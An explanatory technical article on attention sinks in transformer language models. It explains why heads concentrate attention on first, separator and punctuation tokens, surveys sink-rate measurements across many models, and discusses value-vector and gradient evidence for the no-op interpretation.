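# Attention sinks: why transformer heads attend to separator, first and punctuation tokens, and how this misleads readers of attention heatmaps

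## How an attention head works and what its heatmap shows

Transformer language models, such as GPT, Llama, Gemma and Claude, use attention to carry information from one position in a text to another. Each model does this with many small units, called attention heads, that work in parallel. An attention sink is a pattern in which many positions direct most of their attention to a single token that carries little meaning, usually the first token, a separator or a full stop.

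Researchers usually see the pattern in a heatmap of one head's attention weights, which has a row for each position that attends and a column for each token it can attend to, with darker cells for larger weights. Often the plot for an ordinary sentence shows one dark vertical stripe over the first token and almost nothing elsewhere, rather than links between an object and its verb or a pronoun and a name. The LessWrong post *the curious case of the bos token* plots the average attention pattern in each layer of three models on a short prompt, and Llama 3.2 puts substantially more weight on the first token than Gemma 2 does. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that in GPT2-Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, the first token was the most attended one for 76% of query-head pairs and received 52% of all attention over a large sample of web text. The first word of a web page rarely has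 much to do with a word several hundred places later, so relevance alone is unlikely to explain the stripe.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, whose tokenizer splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 into "1" and "776".

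Tokenizers also add special tokens that aren't in the original text. BERT, a Google model from 2018 that reads a whole passage at once, gets a [CLS] token at the start of its input and a [SEP] token at the end, with another [SEP] between the texts if there are two. During training, BERT uses the vector at the [CLS] position to predict whether the second text really followed the first, while [SEP] only marks a boundary. Many models that generate text from left to right have a beginning-of-sequence token, or BOS, instead. Whether a plot contains one can depend on the software used. According to *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, TransformerLens, a library for inspecting GPT-style models, puts a BOS token in front by default, even for models that never saw one in training, because heads tend to use position 0 as a resting state. Without a BOS token, the stripe in a GPT-2 heatmap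 falls on the first word of the text.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer then adds another vector to it. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at each position the residual stream. Heads can only add to this sum, so a head with nothing useful to contribute at some position does the least harm by adding a vector close to zero, which is called a no-op.

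### Queries, keys and values

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, leaving aside the rescaling that models apply before each layer. A head has three learned matrices and uses them to compute three shorter vectors at every position: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query at position $i$ meets the key at position $j$ in a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights:

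$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key, often 64. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so with $d = 64$ two scores can easily differ by 8. A gap of 8 makes one weight about 3,000 times the other, which leaves the softmax with almost no gradient for training. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ reduces the typical gap to about 1.

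The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

A last learned matrix, the output projection $W_O$, turns $o_i$ into a vector of the right length for the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues describe this step as concatenating the outputs of all heads in a layer and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that the arithmetic is the same if each head multiplies its own output by its own block of that matrix and adds the result to the stream independently, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributes. GPT-2 small and BERT base each have 12 layers of 12 heads.

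In models that generate text, a causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so position $i$ can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and the upper right half of the heatmap is blank. The first token can attend only to itself, with weight 1, and it is the only token that every query can attend to. BERT has no causal mask, so every position can attend to all the others.

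### Why a row has to sum to 1

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, describes each row of attention weights as a probability vector over the tokens that a position attends to. The softmax divides each exponential by the sum of them all, so the weights in a row always add up to 1, even when none of those tokens contains useful information.

In the sequence BOS, "green", "tea", a head that links objects to their verbs has no verb to attend to at "tea". Its scores for all three tokens may therefore be very low, say −10 each, but the softmax still gives each token a weight of 1/3. The weights would be the same if all three scores were 0 or +10, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. No set of finite scores gives a row of zeros. If the BOS token's key gets a score of 4 and the other two get 0, the weights become 0.96, 0.02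 and 0.02. A heatmap with many such rows has a stripe in its first column.

Some recent models relax the constraint. In the two open models that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes, each head has one extra learned number in the denominator of the softmax, which lets the head give no attention to any token. If that number contributes as much as a score of 4 and the three real tokens all score 0, each token gets a weight of about 0.02 and the row sums to about 0.05. Such a head's heatmap can have almost blank rows. Most research on sinks concerns models in which this cannot happen.

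### What the heatmap leaves out

The heatmap displays only the weights $a_{ij}$, but what the head adds to the residual stream depends just as much on the value vectors. In the example, suppose the values of "green" and "tea" are (3, 1) and (−1, 2), ignoring the output projection. If the BOS token has the tiny value (0.1, 0), the weights 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02 give an output of about (0.13, 0.05), which is close to a no-op. An even spread of attention would have given (0.7, 1.0). If the BOS token instead has the value (5, 0), the heatmap is identical but the output is about (4.9, 0.05), and every position with a similar row receives nearly the same large vector.

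The output projection $W_O$ can stretch or shrink a value vector, so it makes sense to measure the vector's size by the length of $W_O v_j$, which is what the head adds to the residual stream when a position gives token $j$ its full attention.

Column labels can mislead readers in a subtler way. Each column is labelled with a token, but the head reads the residual stream at that position, and by the middle layers earlier heads have written a good deal into it. Luger and colleagues traced an example in Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in a remark about having had a real laugh, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and had written information about Zambia into the stream at "a". The later head was responding to the mismatch between Ivory Coast and Zambia.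 When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, while for the other 51 African countries they tried, the median was 0.27. The vector at a position can therefore carry information that the token label doesn't show, even when the token is a full stop or separator.

The heatmap also doesn't show what later layers do with a head's output. A later head or feed-forward network may build on it, ignore it or remove it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of removal in units that read part of the residual stream and write its negative back.

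The causal mask alone can darken the top of the heatmap's first column. If a head spread its attention evenly over the available tokens, row $i$ would give the first token a weight of $1/i$. Averaged over all rows, this weight is 29% for a text of 10 tokens and under 1% for a text of 1,000. A stripe in the first column is therefore weaker evidence of an attention sink when the prompt is very short.

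### The names for the pattern

The earliest names for attention sinks came from people building tools to visualize attention. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) presented a viewer that shows thumbnails of many heads at once. When Vig tried it on GPT-2 small with the text "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", many heads put all their attention on the first token. Vig called this a null pattern and hypothesized that a head produces it when the linguistic property it captures does not occur in the text. Vig suggested giving models a dedicated null position to receive such attention, and expected this to make the plots easier to read, but did not know whether it would improve performance.

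Two months later, Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, ran GPT-2 small on sentences from Wikipedia and found that 57% of attention went to the first token on average, and over 97% in some heads. If each token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token would get about 14% in a sentence of 28 tokens, roughly their average length, so the causal mask explains only a small part of the 57%. They called attention to the first token "null attention" and filtered it out before studying anything else because they considered it uninformative.

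The same month, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, described a similar pattern in BERT, where over half of the attention in the middle layers went to [SEP]. They noticed that heads with a recognisable function attend to [SEP] when that function does not apply. In one head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. They speculated that this attention serves as "a sort of 'no-op'". Elhage and colleagues later similarly described a default or resting position. Their main example was the induction head, which searches for an earlier occurrence of the current token to copy what came after it. If it finds none, it attends to the special token at the start and does nothing.

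Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted chatbots to run on endless text while keeping only recent tokens in memory, and found that the models broke down as soon as the first few tokens were dropped. In MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, Xiao recalls borrowing the word from graph theory, where a sink is a node that receives flow and passes none on. The analogy is loose, because attention points from the query to the attended token, while information travels from the attended token's value vector to the query's position. A token that every position attends to can therefore send information to every position, and whether it does depends on the size of its value vector.

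*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink token as one that gets a lot of attention but contributes little to the meaning or the task. It also gives a numerical test: a token is a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the average token's total by some large factor, for instance 1,000. Since every row sums to 1, the average total is exactly 1, and no token's total can exceed the number of tokens in the text. With a factor of 1,000, then, no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could pass. Studies that count sinks therefore have to choose their thresholds carefully.

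### Three questions for the evidence

"Null attention" and "no-op" are claims about what a head does, but the people who coined them were looking mainly at where its attention went. The two versions of the BOS token above show that a heatmap cannot establish whether a sink means the head does nothing. Finding out requires measuring value vectors, and removing a head or a sink token to see whether the model's predictions change. The answer may also vary with the input, since an induction head that is inactive on one sentence can be active on the next.

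A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere. This constraint doesn't explain why training produces sinks, because spreading the weight evenly would satisfy it as well as concentrating it on one token. It also doesn't explain why the sink is so often the first token.

What a reader can infer from a heatmap depends partly on the sink token's value vector. Vig and Belinkov excluded the first column from their analysis, which is reasonable if attention to that token adds nothing to the head's output. If the sink's value vector is large, excluding the column leaves out part of that output.

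## Counts of how much attention goes to special tokens

A heatmap of one sentence can't show how common attention sinks are, so researchers average each head's attention weights over many texts. Some then report the share of all attention that a token receives, and others report the share of heads whose attention to it exceeds a threshold. The two numbers can differ widely for the same model.

### Separators and full stops in BERT

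Clark and colleagues ran BERT base on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia. Each segment had at most 128 tokens and contained two consecutive paragraphs, each followed by a [SEP] token. For each of the 144 heads, they averaged the attention to each type of token.

In the middle layers, from 6 to 10, the two [SEP] tokens together received over half of the attention. Most segments were 128 tokens long, so two tokens would get about 1/64 of the attention if heads spread it evenly. The observed share is more than 30 times that. Heads in the early layers favoured [CLS], and heads in the deepest layers favoured full stops and commas. Clark and colleagues note that [CLS] and [SEP] occur in every input and that BERT's training never masks them, while full stops and commas are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the". They suggest that being so common may be why BERT treats these tokens differently.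 The version of BERT that ignores capital letters had a similar pattern, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

Four heads put over half of their attention on the previous token on average, and five put over half on the next one. Others, mostly in the lower layers, spread their attention so broadly that no single word got more than about 10% of it.

Clark and colleagues found that over 90% of the attention from [SEP] went to itself and the other [SEP]. This is good evidence against one possible explanation for the attention to [SEP], that the token collects a summary of its segment for other heads to use. If it did, heads should attend broadly over the segment when the query is [SEP]. The token could still have picked up something in the first few layers or through the rest of its attention.

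In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied BERT after further training on tasks such as recognising paraphrases. They sorted about 400 attention maps by hand and classed 30% as "vertical", meaning striped. They then trained an image classifier on these labels and ran it on up to 1,000 examples per task. Depending on the task, only 32% to 61% of maps had a pattern more complicated than stripes, diagonals or blocks. They treat this as an upper limit on the share of heads that could be tracking linguistic structure.

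They expected some stripes to fall on words that matter for the task, so they measured attention to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negations. The stripes fell almost exclusively on [CLS] in the earlier layers and [SEP] in the later ones. A few heads attended more to nouns or negations after the extra training, but the amounts were negligible compared with the attention to [CLS] and [SEP].

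Attention to [SEP] looked strongest on the sentiment task, where each input is a single sentence with only one [SEP]. When an input has two, attention splits between them. Kovaleva and colleagues recorded only the larger share, while Clark and colleagues added the two together, so their figures for [SEP] are not directly comparable.

### The sink rate

Most counts on models that generate text use a measure from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head, they average the attention that token $k$ receives from every position that can attend to it. In a text of $T$ tokens, the average for head $h$ in layer $l$ is

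$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} a_{ik}^{l,h}$$

The sink rate is the share of the model's heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. For a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads,

$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\left(\alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon\right)$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Gu and colleagues say that no principled way of choosing the threshold exists. They settled on 0.3 because it is fairly strict and not too sensitive to the length of the text, and they fixed the length at 64 tokens. At that length, a head that spread its attention evenly would have an average of only 0.07 for the first token, so the causal mask alone can't make a head count as a sink.

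They measured the first token's sink rate on ordinary text, on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and on a single random token repeated 64 times:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

The 99% figure for Llama 3 8B is the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds 0.3. A head averaging 0.31 counts as much as one averaging 0.95, so the first token's share of all attention could be as low as about 30%.

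Attention sinks appear in many kinds of models and ordinary text. Gu and colleagues found them even in Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. In Jamba, where only 4 of the 32 layers use attention, the heads had a sink rate of 88%. The rate hardly changed across 17 sources of text, including patents, legal documents, code and emails.

Training a model to follow instructions and chat made little difference either. The rate changed by less than one percentage point in three Llama models, though it fell from 97% to 88% in Mistral. The sinks are therefore already present after pretraining, when the model first learns to predict text.

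### Random tokens and a repeated token

The sink also appears with random tokens, which have no grammar or topic, so it doesn't depend on the text making sense. But the sink rates were lower on random text, by 22 points in Mistral. This is weak evidence against the no-op reading. If heads attend to the first token when nothing else is relevant, random text might strengthen the sink, since it contains so few real relations between words. The evidence is only weak because the models had never been trained on such text and because the sink rate doesn't change when a head's attention to the first token rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

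Input that repeats one token is more informative, and Gu and colleagues can explain part of the result with a proof. Llama and Mistral encode position by rotating queries and keys, so that the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. Apart from this rotation, positions differ only in their tokens. If every token is "tea", every position starts with the same vector and has the same value vector in the first layer. Any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so attention adds the same thing at every position. The feed-forward network then does the same, and the argument repeats for every later layer. All the keys are therefore equal before rotation, and the first token's key can't stand out.

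Only the rotation can still make the scores differ. Gu and colleagues show that with $t$ repeated tokens, no token can get a weight above

$$\frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi} + t - 1}$$

where $\xi$ is an upper limit on the length of the query times the length of the key. This goes to zero as the text grows, but slowly. If $\xi$ is 5, the limit for 64 tokens is still 0.997. The zeros in the table are therefore mostly an experimental finding, and the proof explains why the first token has no special status.

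In a sense, the sink has spread out rather than disappeared. In ordinary text, the first token usually has massive activations, which are extremely large entries in a few coordinates of its residual stream. When a sequence repeats a single token, all positions are identical, so they all have these entries and look like first tokens.

GPT-2 differs because it adds a separate learned vector to the token at each position, so the first position stays distinguishable even when all the tokens are the same. In that case, 62% of heads still attend to it. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first position's vector with the fifth's, that share fell to 0.2%. When they swapped the two vectors, the fifth token became the sink in 58% of heads.

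Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, repeated the test on five models without a BOS token and again found a sink rate of zero in each. They then put one different token in the first, second or third place of a 64-token sequence. This raised the first token's sink rate to 68–80% in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, and to 42–55% in Qwen2-7B. Once the sequence contains two different tokens, later positions mix their values and no longer match the first. The effect was much weaker in Mistral (7–16%) and almost absent in Pythia-1B (under 1%), so this explanation doesn't fit every model equally well.

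In most of these models, almost any token can serve as the sink if it comes first. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put each vocabulary token in the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there, but they rarely did at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts that hardly occur in the training data. The test measured massive activations, not attention, but the two usually occur together in these models.

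The BOS token can also become a sink away from the first position. Kiya and colleagues swapped it with the 16th token in the three models whose tokenizers add a BOS token. In Llama 2 7B, 76% of heads had a sink at BOS in position 16, and 92% had one at the ordinary token now in first place. In Mistral, the figures were 64% and 17%. Position alone is nearly enough to make a sink in Llama 2, while sinks in Mistral depend much more on the BOS token itself.

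### How the threshold, prompt and length change the number

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the sink rate of the BOS token in three sizes of Llama 3.1, using 170 prompts and a much stricter threshold of 0.8. The rate was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion.

Llama 3 8B had a rate of 99% in the earlier count, and its close successor has 46% here. The models did not necessarily change much between versions, since a head that gives BOS half of its attention counts as a sink in the first study but not in the second. The prompts also differed, so these two figures alone don't reveal how much of the gap comes from the threshold. Kiya and colleagues varied the threshold on the same 64-token Wikipedia texts, again without a BOS token:

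| Model | Above 0.2 | Above 0.3 | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 93% | 92% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 81% |
| Qwen2-7B | 87% | 82% | 74% | 61% |
| Pythia-1B | 74% | 73% | 69% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 23% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

In the two Llama models, most heads score far above 0.3, so the threshold matters little unless it is quite strict. In Qwen2-7B, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 removes more than a quarter of the heads.

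The sink rate can depend heavily on the prompt. At a threshold of 0.3, Mistral's rate is 98% when the prompt starts with a BOS token and 3% when it doesn't. Someone who forgot to add the token could conclude that Mistral has almost no sinks at the first position.

Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate also tends to fall in longer texts, especially with a high threshold. The drop is clearest in Kiya and colleagues' artificial sequences, which repeat one token after a different first token. With a threshold of 0.3, Qwen2-7B's rate fell from 79% for 16 repeats to 38% for 256, and Mistral's fell from 67% to 4%.

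Very short texts cause the opposite problem. In a 16-token text, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token an average of 0.21, which is above a threshold of 0.2. Kiya and colleagues saw this when the input was 16 copies of one token. At a threshold of 0.2, between 75% and 96% of heads counted as having a sink, but at 0.3 fewer than 1% did.

The threshold also affects conclusions about model size. Gu and colleagues saw a clear increase with size only in the Pythia family. Llama 2 had a rate of about 92% at both 7 and 13 billion parameters, but with nearly all heads already over the threshold of 0.3, an increase would have been hard to see. A threshold of 0.8 left more room for an increase, and the rate rose with every step in size. Larger models also have many more heads, so the number of heads below 0.8 grew from about 550 in the smallest Llama 3.1 to about 3,500 in the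 largest, even though their share fell from 54% to 22%.

Barbero and colleagues also write in their introduction that almost 80% of the attention in the largest model goes to BOS. This is different from the sink rate, which is the share of heads over the threshold (78%). If 78% of heads give BOS at least 0.8 of their attention, BOS must receive at least 62% of the attention overall. It could well receive 80%, but that doesn't follow from the sink rate.

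### Counts on newer open models

Models released since then still have sinks at the first token. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured the average attention to the first position in each layer of Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice exam questions. It was concentrated in the deeper layers, although Llama also had high values in its early layers. Barbero and colleagues found that the middle layers of Llama 3.1 attended to BOS the least. How this attention is spread across layers thus seems to vary between models, and perhaps between prompts.

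Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift*, used much longer texts of 4,096 tokens and three small models, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They ranked the heads by their attention to the first token and found that the top tenth gave it 65% to 80% on average. They report that this is about 3,000 times an even share of 1/4,096, but that baseline ignores the causal mask. With the mask, evenly spread attention would give the first token about 0.2%, so the true ratio is a few hundred. The sink is still very strong, and the mask explains almost none of it at this length.

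Chen and colleagues also checked whether the same heads ranked highest on ordinary web pages and on documents from a question-answering benchmark. In Llama 3.2 1B, 47 of the top 52 heads stayed the same, compared with 24 of 34 in Qwen2.5 0.5B and 18 of 34 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. This is compatible with Gu and colleagues' finding that the type of text hardly affects the sink rate, since a model can have a steady number of sinks while different heads rank highest. A list of a model's strongest sink heads may therefore be valid only for the kind of text used to make it.

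Giving a model another place to put its attention doesn't necessarily remove the sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that many heads put a good deal of attention on the first token. The developers tried adding the kind of learned softmax term used in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The term absorbed most of this attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. The developers left the term out of their final design.

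### Sinks away from the first position

Most counts for generative models cover only the first token, so they omit sinks elsewhere. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that found sinks at words with little meaning and no fixed position. According to Sun and colleagues, full stops and newlines can develop massive activations much as first tokens do. In the early layers, these tokens attend mainly to themselves, whatever text comes before them, so they behave nearly like a first token, which has nothing else to attend to.

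Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, searched for sinks at any position in 11 model families. They fed all the models the same 30 solutions to competition maths problems, written by a reasoning model. Some extra sinks form in the same early layer as the one at BOS and last as long. In Llama 2 7B Chat, for example, both the first and the eleventh token of one text were sinks of this kind. Others, which they call secondary sinks, usually appear only in the middle layers, draw less attention than BOS and can disappear after a few layers.

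Secondary sinks were common in some Qwen models and absent from many other models. Wong and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1 8B, CodeLlama or the two smallest Qwen3 models. Over the 30 solutions, Qwen3 8B had 134, Qwen3 14B had 7,662 and Qwen3 32B had 33,727, or over 1,100 per solution. Extra training on mathematics also seems to increase the number, since Qwen2.5 7B had 32 and its mathematical version had 95,854.

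The largest of these numbers should be read with some caution. Wong and colleagues first found such tokens by looking for high attention weights, but for the full count they used a quicker test, which counted a token as a sink if its residual stream pointed in almost the same direction as that of BOS (cosine similarity above 0.95). No head can give a large share of its attention to each of a thousand tokens at once, so many of the counted tokens may individually receive little attention.

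In Qwen3 14B, newlines made up 20% of the secondary sinks, the digit 1 made up 14% and commas 4%. Wong and colleagues describe these tokens as semantically uninformative. That is reasonable for newlines, but a digit in a maths solution may well matter, and digits are common in such texts anyway.

### From attention to function

These counts show how many heads are idle only if the sink contributes nothing to a head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) makes this assumption when it scores each head's importance as one minus the weight the head gives to the sink. On this score, many heads in gpt-oss, Llama and Qwen models look largely inactive, and larger models seem to use a smaller share of their heads. The assumption holds by design in gpt-oss, because the learned term in the softmax has no value vector. In Llama and Qwen, where the sink is a real token,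 it needs separate evidence. Besides counting, Clark and colleagues tested how much changing the attention to [SEP] would affect BERT's predictions.

A low count is just as hard to interpret. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compares two models with softmax attention, one with an added gate on its attention. The gated model gave less attention to the first token, but it also relied more heavily on the end of its context, so the attention no longer given to the first token had not spread evenly over the rest of the text.

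## Measurements of value vectors and gradients at sink tokens

Clark and colleagues based the no-op hypothesis partly on a BERT head, the tenth in layer 8, that links direct objects to their verbs and mostly attends to [SEP] at words that aren't nouns. For 87% of direct objects, the word this head attends to most is the right verb, compared with 40% for a rule that always picks the word two places back.

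This shows when the head attends to [SEP], but not how that attention affects the head's output. If the value vector at [SEP] were large, every word without a verb to attend to would receive the same large vector, and later layers could use that vector as a signal that the word is not a direct object.

### Gradients of the loss

BERT is trained to predict hidden words, and its loss measures how wrong its predictions are. Clark and colleagues computed the gradient of this loss with respect to each attention weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. They found that the gradients for attention to [SEP] become very small from layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] also becomes high. They concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] does not substantially change BERT's outputs, as the no-op hypothesis predicts.

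The chain rule shows how a small value vector would produce this result. Write $f(x_j)$ for the vector that a head adds to the residual stream when it gives token $j$ its full attention, and $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at position $i$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{ij}} = g_i \cdot f(x_j)$$

This is close to zero if $f(x_j)$ is short, if $f(x_j)$ is long but at right angles to $g_i$, or if $g_i$ is short because nothing the head adds at position $i$ would affect the loss much. In the last case, the gradients would be smaller for every token the head attends to from position $i$, not just for [SEP]. The small gradients are therefore good evidence that [SEP] has little influence on the predictions, but weaker evidence that its value vector is small.

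The gradient also treats each weight as if it could change alone, although a row has to sum to 1. If a head moves a small amount of attention $\delta$ from [SEP] to some word $k$, the loss changes by about

$$\delta \, g_i \cdot \left(f(x_k) - f(x_{\text{SEP}})\right)$$

When the [SEP] term is close to zero, this is roughly $\delta \, g_i \cdot f(x_k)$, which can be large. So attention to [SEP] can be harmless even though moving that attention to a word would do damage, as one would expect of a resting position.

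A more serious limit is that gradients are local, meaning each describes the effect of a very small change to one attention weight. Removing all of BERT's attention to [SEP] in dozens of heads at once could change the loss by much more than the gradients suggest, because the later layers are nonlinear.

### Weight times length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the value vectors themselves. Their method relies on the fact that the output projection $W_O$ is linear, so a head can apply it to each value before adding them up and get the same result:

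$$y_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\,(W_V x_j + b_V) = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = W_O\,(W_V x + b_V)$$

Here $y_i$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$, and $b_V$ is a constant vector that BERT adds to every value. Token $j$ contributes $a_{ij} f(x_j)$. Since attention weights are never negative, the length (or norm) of this contribution is

$$\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

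A heatmap shows only the first factor. Suppose a head at the last of four tokens has these weights and lengths:

| Token | Weight | Length of $f(x_j)$ | Weight × length | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 21% |
| she | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 | 25% |
| drinks | 0.07 | 5 | 0.35 | 43% |
| tea | 0.03 | 3 | 0.09 | 11% |

The heatmap has a single dark cell, at BOS, but BOS makes up only 21% of the summed lengths. The word "drinks", which is barely visible in the heatmap, contributes about twice as much.

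A small share for the sink does not yet make the head idle, since the other tokens could still add a lot. For a no-op, the whole output has to be small. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which studies sinks in diffusion language models, uses the triangle inequality to make the connection:

$$\lVert y_i \rVert \le \sum_j a_{ij}\, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

In the example, the output can be no longer than 0.81. If the head split all its attention among the three words in the same proportions, the limit would be 4.27. The sink reduces this limit by a factor of about five, mostly because it takes weight away from long vectors and contributes little itself.

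Kobayashi and colleagues compare their measure with an earlier correction called effective attention. When a text has more tokens than a value vector has dimensions, some changes to a row of attention weights leave the output the same, and effective attention removes the part of the row that has no effect. Short texts usually have no such part, so the correction leaves their weights unchanged. It also removes only what cancels completely, whereas multiplying each weight by the length of the token's value vector discounts the token in proportion to how small that vector is.

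### The results for BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to BERT base, using 992 Wikipedia passages of about 122 tokens each from Clark and colleagues' data. On average, the standard deviation of the transformed vectors' lengths within a head is 22% of the mean, and in one head of layer 2 the lengths range from 0.96 to 12.66. Most of this variation seems to come from the learned matrices, because the vectors that enter the head vary in length by only about 12%.

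[CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas receive large attention weights, as they did in Clark and colleagues' counts, but their contributions are generally small when each weight is multiplied by the length of its value vector. Kobayashi and colleagues take this as support for the no-op reading of [SEP].

They also used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, to check whether attention weight and the length of $f(x)$ offset each other. The correlation was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Special tokens with higher attention weights thus tend to have shorter vectors, while ordinary words show almost no such pattern.

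The −0.69 correlation reflects differences between heads, layers and passages. The heads that attend heavily to [SEP] are mostly the ones in which its value vector is short. Within one head and one passage, a given [SEP] token has a single value vector, whichever word attends to it, so a word that attends more strongly to it can't receive a shorter vector. Kobayashi and colleagues found that short vectors offset large weights in most of BERT's heads when they averaged the weight and the length for each head separately.

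Common words generally have short vectors in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked the vocabulary from most to least common and averaged each token's attention weight and vector length over all 144 heads. The correlation between rank and length was 0.75, and it was still 0.69 without the special tokens, full stops and commas. The correlation between rank and attention weight was only 0.06.

Clark and colleagues suggested that BERT treats [SEP] and punctuation differently because they are so common. Common tokens tend to have short value vectors, but a token's frequency hardly predicts how much attention it gets. Many common words presumably have short value vectors without being sinks, so a short value vector alone doesn't identify a sink. [SEP] stands out because it has both a short value vector and a large attention weight.

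The two measurements on BERT give different information. Length measures how large a vector is, the gradient measures how sensitive later layers are to small changes in it, and neither can be inferred from the other. [SEP] has both small gradients and small contributions in BERT, which makes a stronger case for a no-op than either result would alone.

Only some gradients account for the size of the vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues object that gradient methods ignore it, while Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in a later paper on GPT-2, *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, write that such methods take it into account. Both can be right, depending on which quantity the researcher varies. In the product $a_{ij} f(x_j)$, the derivative with respect to the vector is the attention weight, which doesn't include the vector's size. The derivative with respect to the weight, which Clark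 and colleagues used, is the vector itself.

### Short values in models that generate text

Bricken and Pehlevan ran eight text prompts through two sizes of GPT-2 and plotted the attention each token received against the length of its value vector. Some tokens that received very little attention had very long value vectors. They note that a token with an attention weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice what a token with a value vector of length 1 would contribute if it received all of the attention.

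They also trained two GPT-2 models, one with every value vector rescaled to the same length, and found nearly identical training performance. In the rescaled model, a head can't make its output small by attending to a token with a short value vector. This suggests that GPT-2 can learn well without short value vectors, but the comparison covered only performance, not attention patterns. Heads in the rescaled model may have produced small outputs in other ways, such as by attending to several tokens whose value vectors cancel out.

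In newer models, the sink token itself often has short value vectors. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call this pattern a "value-state drain". They gave Llama 3.1 8B the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." with a BOS token in front. Across all layers and heads, the BOS token's value vectors, measured after the output projection, were much shorter on average than those of the other tokens.

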